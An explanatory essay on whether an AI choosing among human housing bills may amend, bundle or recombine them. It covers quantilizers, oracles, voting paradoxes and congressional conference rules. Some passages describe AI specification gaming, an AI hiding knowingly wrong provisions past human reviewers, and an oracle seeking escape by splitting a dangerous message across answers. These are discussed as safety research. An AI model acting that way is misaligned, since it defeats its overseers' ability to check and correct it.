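# Choosing among human proposals or writing new policy: amendment, bundling and recombination by an AI

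## Why an AI might be limited to choosing among human proposals

Some proposals for keeping a powerful AI safe would let it choose among policies that people have written, but not write its own. Suppose that a legislature adopts this rule and asks an AI to name the best of ten housing bills, each from a different group of members. The AI forecasts the effects of all ten and rates none of them highly. Bill 4 has a sound zoning reform, but also a rent rule that would stop landlords from building. Bill 7 has a better rent rule but no money to enforce it. Bill 9 has the money but little else. A law combining the zoning reform from bill 4, the rent rule from bill 7 and the funding from bill 9 would be better than any of the ten bills, but nobody proposed that combination, even though people wrote every word of it.

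Whether the AI may propose such a law depends on why anyone would impose the restriction. The usual argument begins with the AI's values. An AI that ranks policies needs a score to rank them by, and no one knows how to write a score that includes everything people care about. In an abstract that MIRI's *New paper* reprints, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the example of an AI tasked with making money on the stock market, which may disregard whether it causes a crash. A housing score might likewise count new homes and average rents but omit flood risk.

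A small omission does little harm while the AI compares a handful of ordinary options. It does more harm as the search grows stronger, because the options with the very highest scores are often ones where the score is a poor guide to the real goal. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed this on three simulated toy problems, giving learning programs a score that only approximated the real goal. A car that had to reach a finish line earned its score for being far to the right, and it parked on the right-hand hill. A hopping robot earned its score for leaning forward, and it leaned until it fell over. A pinball program trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever. All three programs did badly at the real goal because they optimized their scores well.

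If an AI writes bills freely, the people checking them may miss harmful flaws. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is difficult, and gets harder as the gap widens. Their plan for Google DeepMind therefore does not rely purely on human overseers. They define misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and one of their examples is an AI that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny although it knows they are wrong. An AI could hide such an error in a long bill with slow effects. An AI that only picks among human bills cannot add hidden flaws to the text, though it can still pick the bill that already has the worst one.

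Human proposals also carry information that the score lacks, because what people habitually do and avoid reflects part of what they failed to write down. Legislatures have passed a great many housing laws, some of them bad, and most of the societies that passed them have survived. Carey illustrated the general point with a teacher and a pupil in *When to use quantilization*, an essay of the same year. The teacher may forget to list some possible failures in the instructions, but should not leave out mistakes that the teacher makes often.

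### The quantilizer and its guarantee

In 2015 Taylor turned this intuition into a formal definition, with a proof. A quantilizer is an AI that starts from a base distribution, a trusted probability distribution over options. Here the options are policies, and each has the probability that people would propose it. The quantilizer ranks the policies by its own score, then picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution instead of taking the best policy. With q = 1 it imitates people. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches choosing the highest-scoring policy that people would ever propose.

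The proof takes two steps. Write D(a) for the probability of option a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Options below the cut get Q(a) = 0. The options above the cut held a total probability of q before and hold all of it now, so each grows by a factor of 1/q. (An option that straddles the cut grows by less.) No option therefore becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was:

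Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every option a.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as damage that the score leaves out. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of Q(a)·c(a) over all options. Replacing each Q(a) with the larger D(a)/q can only raise the sum, because no c(a) is below zero:

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

The sum on the right is the expected cost of drawing from the base distribution, which here is people's own proposals. So the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that amount, or ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or that it exists.

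Suppose one human proposal in 10,000 is a disaster that does one million units of hidden harm, and the rest do none. Enacting a random proposal then does 100 units of harm in expectation. A 0.1-quantilizer does at most 1,000, because it picks the disaster at most once in 1,000 times. If the disaster has the highest score, an AI that always picks the highest-scoring proposal will enact it and do one million units of harm.

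The price is a lower score. The quantilizer settles for a typical member of the top tenth when something better was available, and MIRI accepts that the method reduces the benefits of a very capable AI along with the risks. Taylor also proved that the trade is as good as it can be. Call a limit on how many times likelier any option may become a probability-ratio cap. Among all the ways of choosing that respect a given cap, quantilizing gets the highest expected score. (Another common limit, the KL divergence, restrains only an average measure of the change.)

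This reasoning closely fits the ten housing bills. Whichever bill the AI picks, its hidden cost cannot exceed the total for all ten, which is ten times their average. Choosing the best of ten whole bills therefore has the same tenfold bound as a 0.1-quantilizer.

The law assembled from bills 4, 7 and 9 has no such bound, because it was never on the list. Its parts may do damage together that none of them did in its original bill. Carey shows that if a method gives any chance to an option whose base probability is zero, its possible loss has no limit. If people do sometimes write laws like the assembled one, its base probability is small rather than zero, and a bound exists but can be very large. For example, if people would propose exactly this combination one time in a million, an AI that picks it outright makes it a million times likelier, and the bound on the cost grows by the same factor.

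Even for whole bills, the guarantee's value depends on the base distribution, because a tenfold increase in expected harm is tolerable if the harm starts small but may not be if it starts large. If lobbyists write most of the bills, the AI chooses mostly from their work and can increase its share among the bills selected. The bound also weakens when choices are repeated, as they are in legislatures. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason may be that the increases multiply, so if each choice at q = 0.1 makes an outcome ten times likelier, a particular sequence of three choices may become a thousand times likelier.

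Carey found a further condition that applies when hidden effects can be good as well as bad. In the base distribution, a few proposals with huge unscored benefits may cancel a few with huge unscored harms, so the average looks harmless. A quantilizer may then keep the harms and drop the benefits. If neither benefits nor harms are limited, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee on their total. The bound on harm alone still holds, but to rely on it, a legislature has to believe that the harms in human proposals are small in themselves, not just offset by benefits.

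Carey's experiments also had mixed results. Quantilizers beat the full optimizer in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. This is decent evidence that staying near human behavior prevents the worst failures, but there is little evidence that a quantilizer does much better than the people it copies. *Quantilization*, an entry on the AI safety discussion site LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

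### The oracle with a fixed list

Work on oracles, AI systems whose only action is to answer questions, proposes a stricter limit. An oracle can still do harm through its answers, for instance by persuading its users to give it more control. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes the worst case, in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle has the goal of escaping and at least one possible answer would let it do so. One of the paper's two remedies is the "low-bandwidth" oracle. People draw up a list of permitted answers, make sure none could lead to an escape, and let the oracle pick one. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". A longer one might name the companies on a stock exchange, if the question is which share will do best next week.

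A low-bandwidth oracle that picks among ten bills contributes no wording of its own, and its whole output is a number from one to ten. It optimizes without restraint within the list, so every item has to be safe, whereas a quantilizer can be safe with some bad options on the list because it limits how often it picks them. Ten bills from a legislature meet the oracle's standard only if someone has examined each of them on the assumption that a hostile and very clever reader will do the choosing, which ordinary committee scrutiny does not aim to do.

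Armstrong and O'Rourke also recognized that answers that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the rest. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest breaking the question into parts that people can verify one at a time, and rewarding the oracle for a single answer only, so that it gains nothing from a plan spread over several.

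Laws have the same weakness. Suppose one housing bill lets an agency suspend planning rules in an emergency, and another lets the same agency declare an emergency. Each provision may be tolerable on its own, but together they let the agency suspend planning rules whenever it likes. This is an interaction, an effect that two or more provisions have together but none has alone. Verifying the parts one at a time, as Armstrong and O'Rourke advise, helps only where the parts do not interact.

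They also faced the more practical difficulty of telling whether the oracle chose well. For a list of research projects, they suggest funding both the oracle's pick and a random project from the list, then rewarding the oracle based on the difference between their results. A country cannot enact two rival housing laws in the same place, but it could try each in a different region.

### Five operations and two powers

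An AI could do several things with the ten bills besides picking one. In the table, a provision is the smallest part of a bill that could stand or be removed on its own, and a candidate is a text that a person or system puts forward for choice or ranking.

| Term | Meaning | With the housing bills |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Choosing one whole proposal, unaltered, from those that people submitted | The AI names bill 4 |
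| Amendment | Changing the text of one proposal by adding, deleting or replacing words | The AI strikes the rent rule from bill 4 |
| Bundling | Joining separate measures so that they stand or fall together | The AI puts bills 4 and 7 to a single vote |
| Recombination | Building one policy from provisions taken from several proposals | The AI joins parts of bills 4, 7 and 9 into a new candidate |
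| Generation | Producing a policy that no person submitted, by whatever route | Any result of the three operations above, or a bill written from nothing |

An AI can generate new policy by amending, bundling or recombining human proposals. If generation means producing any text that no person submitted, then even correcting a misspelled street name counts. Bundling fits this definition less clearly because it need not change a word, but it prevents a member who supports bill 4 and opposes bill 7 from voting differently on the two. The amount of text changed is therefore a poor guide to how much the AI has done.

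Limiting an AI to human proposals gives it the power to choose policies but leaves the power to write them with people, who hold both powers in an ordinary legislature. If the AI wrote all the proposals and people chose among them, the AI would control people's options, although this arrangement seems safer because people have the last word. An AI that recombines provisions and then picks the result holds both powers, and with enough provisions to draw on, it could assemble almost any policy.

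Governments have so far given AI some of the work of drafting laws and regulations. Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) reports that the United Arab Emirates announced a plan in April 2025 to use AI to write new laws and revise existing ones. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. In the US House of Representatives, staff and outside groups draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT, according to Politico reporting cited in Stan (2026), *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*. One adviser to the House's drafting office said that its lawyers spend longer repairing such bills than they would spend writing them. The Italian Senate keeps closer to human texts, using AI to group similar amendments and spot overlaps, according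 to Stokel-Walker (2026), *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*

In all these cases people formally make the decision, but they may have little control over it in practice. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that the Transportation Department's plan would have language models make decisions, not just support the officials who make them. The person who presented the plan told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. One employee took this to mean that the staff's job would be "to proofread this machine product".

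## Ten bills of twenty provisions: how mixing multiplies the options

Suppose the ten housing bills all cover the same twenty points. Provision 1 of each bill limits the height of new buildings, provision 2 regulates rent increases, provision 3 sets the budget for enforcement, and so on. Each bill words every point differently, so their sponsors have written 200 different provisions in total. Real bills overlap, skip points and copy one another, but this simplified case makes it possible to count the options each operation gives an AI.

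An AI that must choose one whole bill has ten options. If it may delete provisions from a single bill, it can keep or delete each of the twenty, which gives 2^20, or about a million, possible laws (counting the untouched bill and an empty one). If it may recombine without limits, taking each provision from any of the ten bills, it has ten choices for each of twenty provisions, which gives 10^20 possible laws. Only ten of those are bills that somebody proposed. A computer that read a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years to read them all.

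The table also gives these counts in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one option out of N takes log₂ N bits.

| What the AI may do | Possible laws | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one whole bill | 10 | 3.3 |
| Delete provisions from one given bill | 2^20, about 1 million | 20 |
| Delete provisions from any one of the ten | about 10.5 million | 23.3 |
| Mix the provisions of any two bills | about 47 million | 25.5 |
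| Take each provision from any bill | 10^20 | 66.4 |
| The same, and leave out any provision | 11^20, about 6.7 × 10^20 | 69.2 |

Deletion adds no words at all, yet it gives the AI about 100,000 times as many options as whole-bill choice does.

### What each bit permits

Bits are useful here because they also measure the strength of a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of human proposals. A quantilizer scores roughly as well as an optimizer that always picks the best option it can express in log₂(1/q) bits.

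The limited optimizer picks the highest-scoring of N equally likely proposals. A quantilizer with q = 1/N picks it too, because that proposal alone fills the top 1/N of the base distribution. With ten equally likely bills and q = 0.1, for example, the quantilizer does at least as well as the limited optimizer.

For the other half, proposals are drawn at random from the base distribution and numbered, and the optimizer picks one number. If q = 0.01, each draw has a 1 percent chance of landing in the top hundredth. The chance that none lands there is 37 percent with 100 draws and below 1 percent with 500. An optimizer that can pick any number up to 500 will therefore almost always match or beat the quantilizer. Specifying one of 500 numbers takes 9 bits, while log₂(1/q) is 6.6. The gap stays at a little over two bits however small q becomes, because about 5/q draws are always enough.

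The limit on harm also carries over. A disastrous proposal can win only if it is on the numbered list, and with N random draws the chance of that is at most N times its base probability. Each further bit doubles N and therefore doubles this limit. Choosing among ten whole bills takes 3.3 bits, so the chance can rise at most tenfold. At 66.4 bits, the chance could rise by a factor of up to 10^20, so the limit would offer no protection.

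A quantilizer's safety depends partly on where its options came from, which a count of bits leaves out. Three bits are enough to do great harm if every option on the list is harmful. One could object that a quantilizer is only a narrow output channel, and that anyone who distrusts narrow channels as a safeguard should distrust quantilizers too, but this is fair only as a point about strength.

Drawing whole proposals is also a slow way to gain bits. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilizers from AI systems trained to imitate people, points out that this method takes a lot of computation for a small gain in optimization. To reach the top thousandth of proposals, a gain of ten bits, the AI has to draw and score about a thousand of them. Gaining 66 bits this way would take about 10^20 draws. The essay concludes that such an AI is about as safe as the people it imitates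 and not much more powerful, and that whatever makes it more powerful also makes it less safe.

Mixing removes this obstacle if the AI's score for a law is the sum of its scores for the provisions. The AI then has to score only the 200 provisions that people wrote and take the best of ten for each of the twenty positions in the bill. Those 200 evaluations are enough to find the highest-scoring of 10^20 possible laws. A legislature that relies on the difficulty of searching to limit the AI would lose that protection as soon as it allowed recombination.

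### Twenty cautious choices do not make a cautious law

Limiting each choice separately may not keep the AI cautious about the law as a whole. Suppose a legislature tells the AI to quantilize each of the twenty provisions at q = 0.1, so that it picks each one from the top tenth of what people wrote. This can make a provision ten times more likely to be chosen than if it came from a random bill. These increases multiply, as they do over repeated choices, so the finished law can be 10^20 times more likely. A quantilizer choosing among whole laws would need q = 10^-20 to allow the same increase, which would make it practically a full optimizer.

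A less selective rule does not help much. If the AI picks at random from the better half of the versions of each provision, it doubles the probability of each version in that half, and over twenty provisions the factors still multiply to 2^20, about a million. To keep the factor for the whole law within ten, the AI can raise probabilities by only about 12 percent at each provision. It could do this by dropping the worst of the ten versions of each provision and choosing at random among the other nine, which gives a factor of (10/9)^20, or about 8.2.

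The same thing happens with any long series of actions. Suppose a plan consists of 100 actions whose scores are independent, follow a bell curve and add up. A plan at the 99th percentile scores 2.3 standard deviations above the average plan, but because that advantage is spread over 100 actions, the average action in it is only at about the 59th percentile. A plan in which every action is at the 99th percentile scores 23 standard deviations above average. Choosing a 99th-percentile plan therefore stays within what people do. Choosing 100 actions at the 99th percentile does not, because if people choose their actions independently, the chance that someone picks from the top hundredth 100 times in a row is 10^-200.

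Each of the twenty points has one best version. These versions are spread across ten bills, so the average bill has two of them, while a law that combines the best version of each point has all twenty.

Leaving the human range may be the purpose. A legislature that wants a better law than anyone has proposed wants something people are unlikely to propose, and no rule can both allow this and confine the AI to likely proposals. Choosing moderately at each point may also do some good, since every provision in the result is one that somebody seriously proposed. But this is a different benefit from the guarantee, which covers whole policies.

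### When the tenfold bound survives

How much a legislature loses by allowing mixing depends on how harm arises. When the AI picks a whole bill, the hidden cost is at most ten times the average bill's, provided that no bill's cost is below zero. Now suppose that costs add across provisions. Write C(b) for the hidden cost of bill b and c(b, j) for the cost of its version of provision j, so that C(b) is the sum of c(b, j) over the twenty provisions. A mixed law takes provision j from some bill, m(j). Its cost is the sum of c(m(j), j) over all j. If no provision has a cost below zero, replacing the cost of the chosen version with the total for all ten versions of that provision can only raise the sum:

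C(mixed law) = Σⱼ c(m(j), j) ≤ Σⱼ Σ_b c(b, j) = Σ_b C(b) = 10 × the average bill's cost.

This is the same bound as for whole bills. Although the AI has 10^20 laws to choose from, its choice can do at most ten times the hidden harm of an average bill, so a huge number of options is not dangerous in itself.

Mixing brings the AI closer to the bound, however. Suppose that for each of the twenty provisions, one of the ten versions does 100 units of hidden harm and the others do none, and that every bill contains exactly two of the bad versions. An AI that chooses a whole bill then does 200 units of harm whichever it picks. An AI that mixes can collect all twenty bad versions and do 2,000. It will do so if whatever causes the harm also raises the score, as when a version saves money by leaving out a safety inspection.

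The proof also requires every provision, not only every bill, to have a cost of zero or more. Suppose bill 3 lets builders drain a marsh, which adds 100 units of flood damage, and also funds a flood wall elsewhere that prevents 100 units. The other nine bills do neither. All ten bills then have a flood cost of zero, and ten times zero is zero. But a mixed law that takes the marsh provision from bill 3 and the wall provision from any other bill, which builds no wall, does 100 units of damage. An AI whose score leaves out floods will choose this mix, because draining the marsh makes room for homes and the wall costs money.

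### Harm that belongs to a pair

The bound does not hold when provisions interact. Under bill 2, a building application counts as approved if the planning office does not answer within thirty days. The office receives 1,000 applications a month, and bill 2 provides enough staff to examine 1,200. To save money, bill 6 cuts the staff so that the office can examine only 600 a month, but it keeps the rule that nobody may build without a signed approval.

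Under bill 2, the staff read every application in time. Under bill 6, 400 applications a month join a queue, which is slow but safe. A law that combines bill 2's approval rule with bill 6's staff cut approves 400 unread applications a month, and sooner or later one of them will be for a block of flats on a flood plain. A score that counts new homes and public spending ranks this law above both bills because it approves more buildings with fewer staff.

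None of the ten bills contains this pair of provisions, so the pair could do more harm than any of those bills would. Deleting a provision can cause the same failure. If the AI strikes the staffing provision from bill 2 and the office's existing staff are too few, applications again go through unread.

A mixed law has many chances to contain such a pair, because twenty provisions make 190 pairs. If the AI draws each provision from a randomly chosen bill, any two provisions have a one in ten chance of coming from the same bill. On average, then, 19 of the pairs come from a single bill, and the other 171 are combinations that no sponsor put together.

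Checking all the possible pairs in advance would be hard but perhaps feasible. The 200 provisions can form 17,100 pairs that appear in no bill. At twenty minutes each, one person could examine them in about three working years. But some harms arise only when three provisions are combined, and there are 1,128,600 new combinations of three, which would take one person about two centuries at the same rate. A team of AI systems could check them much faster, though the legislature would have to trust those systems to report what they found.

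Human bills can also contain provisions that interact badly. These interactions do not weaken the bound for whole bills, because C(b) includes everything that bill b does. Sponsors who put two provisions in the same bill also at least had a chance to consider them together.

The legislature could try to restore the guarantee by adopting a base distribution that takes each provision from a random bill. Every mix then has a probability of 10^-20 instead of zero, but an AI that picks one mix outright makes it 10^20 times likelier. If the AI instead quantilizes over whole mixed laws at q = 0.1, no mix becomes more than ten times likelier. Expected harm is then at most ten times the average harm of a random mix, but a typical mix contains 171 untried pairs of provisions, so nobody has much reason to think that this average is small.

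### Voters can assemble a law that nobody chose

People produce the same effect without any AI when they vote separately on linked questions. Suppose three voters decide on rent subsidies, loans for builders and new public flats, and the city can afford only two of these programs. The first voter approves subsidies and loans, the second subsidies and flats, and the third loans and flats. Each program gets two votes out of three, so all three pass, a combination that nobody chose and the city cannot pay for. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, interprets the example as a budget limit that every voter respects but the majority decisions together break.

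Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour found in *The paradox of multiple elections* (1998) that the winning combination in such cases can be the one with the fewest votes. Their preprint of the paper gives a more extreme example, with four questions and eleven voters. Two voters choose YYYN, two YYNY, two YNYY and two NYYY, while three choose NNNN. Every question passes by six votes to five, so the result is YYYY, which nobody chose and which is the opposite of the most popular ballot, NNNN.

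Brams and his coauthors also had images of about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County, cast in November 1990, when Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. No voter in the county chose the winning side on all 28. As they recognized, this is less striking than it sounds, because 28 yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations of answers, so most combinations were bound to get no votes. The most common ballot was blank on all 28 propositions (1.75 percent), and the next most common was "no" on all of them (1.72 percent). Only 0.29 percent of voters followed the full list of recommendations in the *Los Angeles Times*.

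Three of the propositions make a better test, because they were closely related and have only eight combinations. One would have banned clear-cutting and borrowed $742 million to buy redwood forests, another would have borrowed $340 million for water projects, and the third would have borrowed $437 million for parks and wildlife. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker found in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?* that 25.8 percent of the county's voters supported all three and 25.3 percent opposed all three. But majorities in the county supported the forest and parks measures and opposed the water measure, a combination that only 5.9 percent of voters had chosen and that ranked fifth of the eight. The water measure failed there by less than two percentage points, so a small shift on that one question would have produced the most popular combination.

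Legislators can get the same sort of result. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed President Clinton's budget in August and the North American Free Trade Agreement in November. According to the preprint, only 18 percent of members voted for both, while 36 percent supported only the trade agreement and 32 percent only the budget.

Few people chose the winning package, but counts like these don't show whether many people disliked it. Brams and his coauthors made the same point about one of their own examples. A combination that is nobody's first choice can be a compromise that most people accept, and the assembled housing law might be one.

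Lacy and Niou (2000) showed in *A Problem with Referendums* that the winning combination can be far worse than a compromise. In the extreme case, every voter ranks it last. *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, a textbook chapter on referendums, illustrates this with three roommates who vote on buying a grill, a foosball table and faster internet. Each likes all three ideas but believes they can't afford them all. If each votes for a different pair, as in the housing example, all three purchases pass. If each also thinks running out of money is the worst result, the outcome is everyone's last choice.

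The result depends on how people vote when their answer to one question depends on another. Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, describe five residents deciding on a swimming pool and a tennis court. Two want only the pool, two want only the court, and all four would rather have neither than both. The fifth wants both. If everyone votes for what is in their favorite package, the pool and the court each pass three to two, and the town builds both, the worst outcome for four of the five. Lang and Xia note that experiments support the assumption that people vote this optimistically, but they consider it arbitrary. A resident who wanted only the pool but expected the court to pass would vote against the pool.

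### When separate decisions are safe

A voter has separable preferences if what she wants on any of the questions never depends on the results of the others. *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (Bjorkman, Gravelle and Hodge, 2018) gives the example of a voter who would accept a higher property tax only if a plan to improve roads also passes. Her preferences are not separable, and she cannot express them on a ballot with a separate box for each question.

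If all voters have separable preferences, the result cannot be everyone's last choice. On any question, a majority voted for the winning answer, and because their preferences are separable, they prefer the actual result to the same result with that answer reversed, so the actual result is not their last choice. The textbook chapter also states a stronger theorem, that if some combination would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, separate votes will select it.

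A person who judges a law by adding up the costs of its provisions has separable preferences, meaning she can pick her favorite version of each provision without looking at the rest. If her judgment depends on pairs of provisions, such as the approval rule and the staff cut, she can't fully judge one without knowing about the other. An AI that asked people to rate the 200 provisions one by one and combined the highest-rated ones would therefore miss any objection to a pair.

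Such preferences may be rare. With two yes-or-no questions, a voter can rank the four combinations in 24 ways, and Brams and his coauthors counted only eight in which her preferred answer to each question doesn't depend on the outcome of the other. With three questions, only 384 of 40,320 possible rankings have this independence, less than 1 percent. These figures overstate the problem, since real voters do not pick rankings at random. Brams and his coauthors suspected that most of the Californians who supported or opposed all three environmental measures had nearly independent views. They saw more difficulty for people in the middle, such as a voter who wanted two of the three measures to pass and cared which two.

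Even when issues are separable, a policy made up of provisions that each have majority support can lose a vote as a whole. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) gives an example with five voters and three independent, equally important proposals. One voter supports only the first proposal, one only the second and one only the third, while the other two support all three. Each proposal therefore has a majority of three to two. But the first three voters each disagree with two-thirds of the combined policy, so they would vote it down by three to two. Dropping the third proposal leaves a policy that wins by four to one. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer proved that some policy can always avoid defeat while departing from the majority answer on fewer than half of the issues, so a law with twenty yes-or-no provisions never needs more than nine departures.

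Majority voting gives some protection against bad pairs of provisions. Suppose that no bill contains both the automatic approval rule and the staff cut, and that the AI may include a provision only if more than half of the bills have it. It can never include both, because if more than half of the bills had each one, at least one bill would have both. Grandi proved a general version of this for an odd number of voters. If every voter respects a rule that involves at most two questions, such as "not both" or "this only if that", the majority result respects it too. Rules that can't be reduced to such pairs, like the limit of two housing programs out of three, have no such protection. Free mixing doesn't protect against bad pairs either, because an AI that may take any provision from any bill needs only one bill to contain each half.

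Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018) note in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* that voting on whole packages avoids these paradoxes, because every voter can take the interactions into account. But nobody can rank a million packages, let alone 10^20. Lang and Xia warn that if voters name only their favorites, every package may end up with a single vote.

Lacy and Niou recommended voting on one question at a time and announcing each result before the next vote, or letting voters trade support across questions. Both methods prevent the outcome that everyone ranks last, and both are easier in a legislature than in a referendum. But Lang and Xia found that voting in sequence prevents that outcome only because voters know every earlier result when they cast the last vote, so the protection weakens as the number of questions grows. They constructed a case with three questions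 in which voting in sequence produces a package that every voter ranks below four of the other seven.

Brams and his coauthors preferred to let people vote directly on small packages of related questions. They imagined sorting California's 28 propositions into about ten groups of two or three, so that voters could approve or rank the four to eight combinations within each group. The ballot would have had 60 to 90 choices. Somebody would also have had to decide which propositions belonged together, and voters could have expressed views only on the interactions that person had noticed.

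## US conference committees: merging two bills within the range of their differences

The US Congress lets a small group of its members combine two bills into a third, under rules that are supposed to keep the result close to what the two houses have already passed. A bill becomes law only if the House of Representatives and the Senate pass exactly the same text. When they pass different versions, they can appoint a conference committee, a panel from both houses, to negotiate a single version. The panel's members, called conferees, vote separately by house, and a majority from each house has to sign the agreement, called a conference report. Each house then accepts or rejects the report as a whole and cannot amend it.

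The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving Legislative Differences in Congress* (2026) describes the limits on what conferees may write. They may not change or strike text that is identical in both versions. They may settle differences between the versions, but may not add matter that neither house sent them. Each settlement must also fall within the "scope of the differences", which is the range from the House position to the Senate position. If the House votes $1 billion for a program and the Senate votes $2 billion, the conferees may agree on either figure or anything in between, but not on $900 million or $2.1 billion.

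Often only one house's bill addresses a point. The other house's position is then taken to be existing law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Conferees* (2021). Suppose the law gives a planning office 90 days to answer a building application, the House votes to cut this to 30, and the Senate bill does not mention it. The conferees may adopt 30 days, keep 90 or settle on a number in between, such as 60, but they may not choose 20 or 120.

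Conferees also may not delete words in a way that makes the measure broader than both versions. Suppose the House bill offers rent aid to veterans over 60, and the Senate bill offers it to veterans with disabilities. If the conferees struck both conditions, every veteran would qualify, a result neither house voted for.

### A range for each item but none for the total

Suppose the two houses pass housing budgets with three programs each, in billions of dollars.

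| Program | House | Senate | Lowest allowed | Highest allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent aid | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Loans for builders | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Public flats | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 5 | 10 |

The House wants to spend $7 billion and the Senate $8 billion. If the conferees take the higher figure on every item, they will spend $10 billion, and if they take the lower, $5 billion. The rules allow both. The Congressional Research Service explains that the range applies to each item separately, so the sum may be higher or lower than either house's total unless the bills themselves state a total. In steps of $1 billion, the conferees can choose among 18 budgets. The houses passed only two of these, and eight have totals below $7 billion or above $8 billion.

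The scope of the differences depends on what the two versions provide, not on the effects of those provisions. A figure between the two can therefore produce a worse result than either original. If $1 billion repairs an old bridge and $2 billion builds a new one, $1.5 billion may pay for only part of a new bridge.

### Text has no midpoint

Most provisions can't be ordered like numbers, so it can be hard to tell whether a compromise lies between the two bills. Suppose the House bill caps rent increases at the rate of inflation, while the Senate bill sets up a tribunal to hear tenants' complaints. The conferees agree on a tribunal that sets a different cap for each district. One member may see this as a fair midpoint, while another may object that neither house voted to let a tribunal set rent caps.

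The range of differences is harder to identify when the second house to act strikes the first house's entire text and inserts its own, as it typically does. The two houses then formally disagree about everything. There is no numbered list of differences with a House position and a Senate position on each, and the two texts may be organized so differently that nobody could write one. The conferees instead write a conference substitute, a third version that replaces both. The Congressional Research Service acknowledges that this substitute could take an approach that neither house has considered on the floor.

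House rules are meant to prevent this by requiring the substitute to be a germane (relevant) modification of the matter in dispute, with no specific new matter. Senate precedents are looser and let conferees report any germane bill. So a rule that limits a spending figure to an exact range may require little more of a rewritten bill than that it stay on the same subject.

### Objections and waivers

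The limits take effect only if a member objects by raising a point of order, and the presiding officer rules on it. In the House, a sustained objection to a single provision outside the scope defeats the whole report. In the Senate, the presiding officer can strike only the new matter, and senators then vote on whether to send the rest to the House as an amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Rules Restricting the Content of Conference Reports* describes this Senate procedure.

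Both houses can waive the limits. The House can adopt, by majority vote, a special rule from its Rules Committee that blocks points of order. It can also suspend the rules if two-thirds of those voting agree, or waive them by unanimous consent. The Senate needs the votes of three-fifths of its members, normally 60.

The defense bill that Congress passed in December 2023 is an example of these procedures. The conference report included a four-month extension of Section 702, a surveillance law under which the government collects foreigners' communications and sometimes Americans' conversations too. Senator Rand Paul forced a vote on removing the extension, and 34 senators joined him, according to *Dr. Rand Paul Fights to Protect Civil Liberties* (Office of Senator Rand Paul, 2023). The Senate waived all points of order by 65 votes to 35 and then adopted the report by 87 to 13 (Senate Democrats,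 *Wrap Up For Wednesday, December 13, 2023*, 2023).

House leaders feared they lacked a majority for a special rule, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *House sends final NDAA to Biden's desk* (2023), so they brought up the final NDAA under a motion to suspend the rules instead. Members have to raise points of order before debate begins, and Representative Griffith asked how he could do that in time, according to the Congressional Record. The chair replied that nobody had yet called up the bill. Once somebody did, the motion to suspend the rules blocked the point of order.

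### Provisions that neither house passed

Grossman (2006) makes the most detailed case that these limits had failed, arguing in *Tricameral Legislating* that conference committees had in effect become a third house of Congress. In 2003 and 2004 the House Rules Committee issued 28 special rules for conference reports, and all 28 waived every point of order. The committee's Democratic minority, which had reason to complain, made this count, but the special rules are public, so the count can be checked.

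The Senate weakened its limits through a series of rulings. In 1982 its presiding officer ruled that when one house had replaced the other's entire bill, conferees could add anything not entirely irrelevant to the subject. In 1985 senators overruled the chair to extend this lenient test to all conference reports. In 1996 they overruled the chair again to keep a change to railway labor law in an aviation bill, and Grossman says this left no limit at all. The Senate restored the rule in 2000, but only in its lenient form. It has since allowed single provisions to be struck and required 60 votes to waive the rule, so Grossman's description of the Senate is partly out of date.

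Some of Grossman's examples clearly violate the ban on new matter. In 2002 a conference report on the new Homeland Security Department gained a provision protecting the drug company Eli Lilly from lawsuits over a vaccine preservative. Neither house had passed it, and at first nobody could find out who had added it. In 1997 the leaders of both houses added $50 billion in tax breaks for tobacco companies to the report on a tax bill, using 47 words on page 322 of the 809-page bill.

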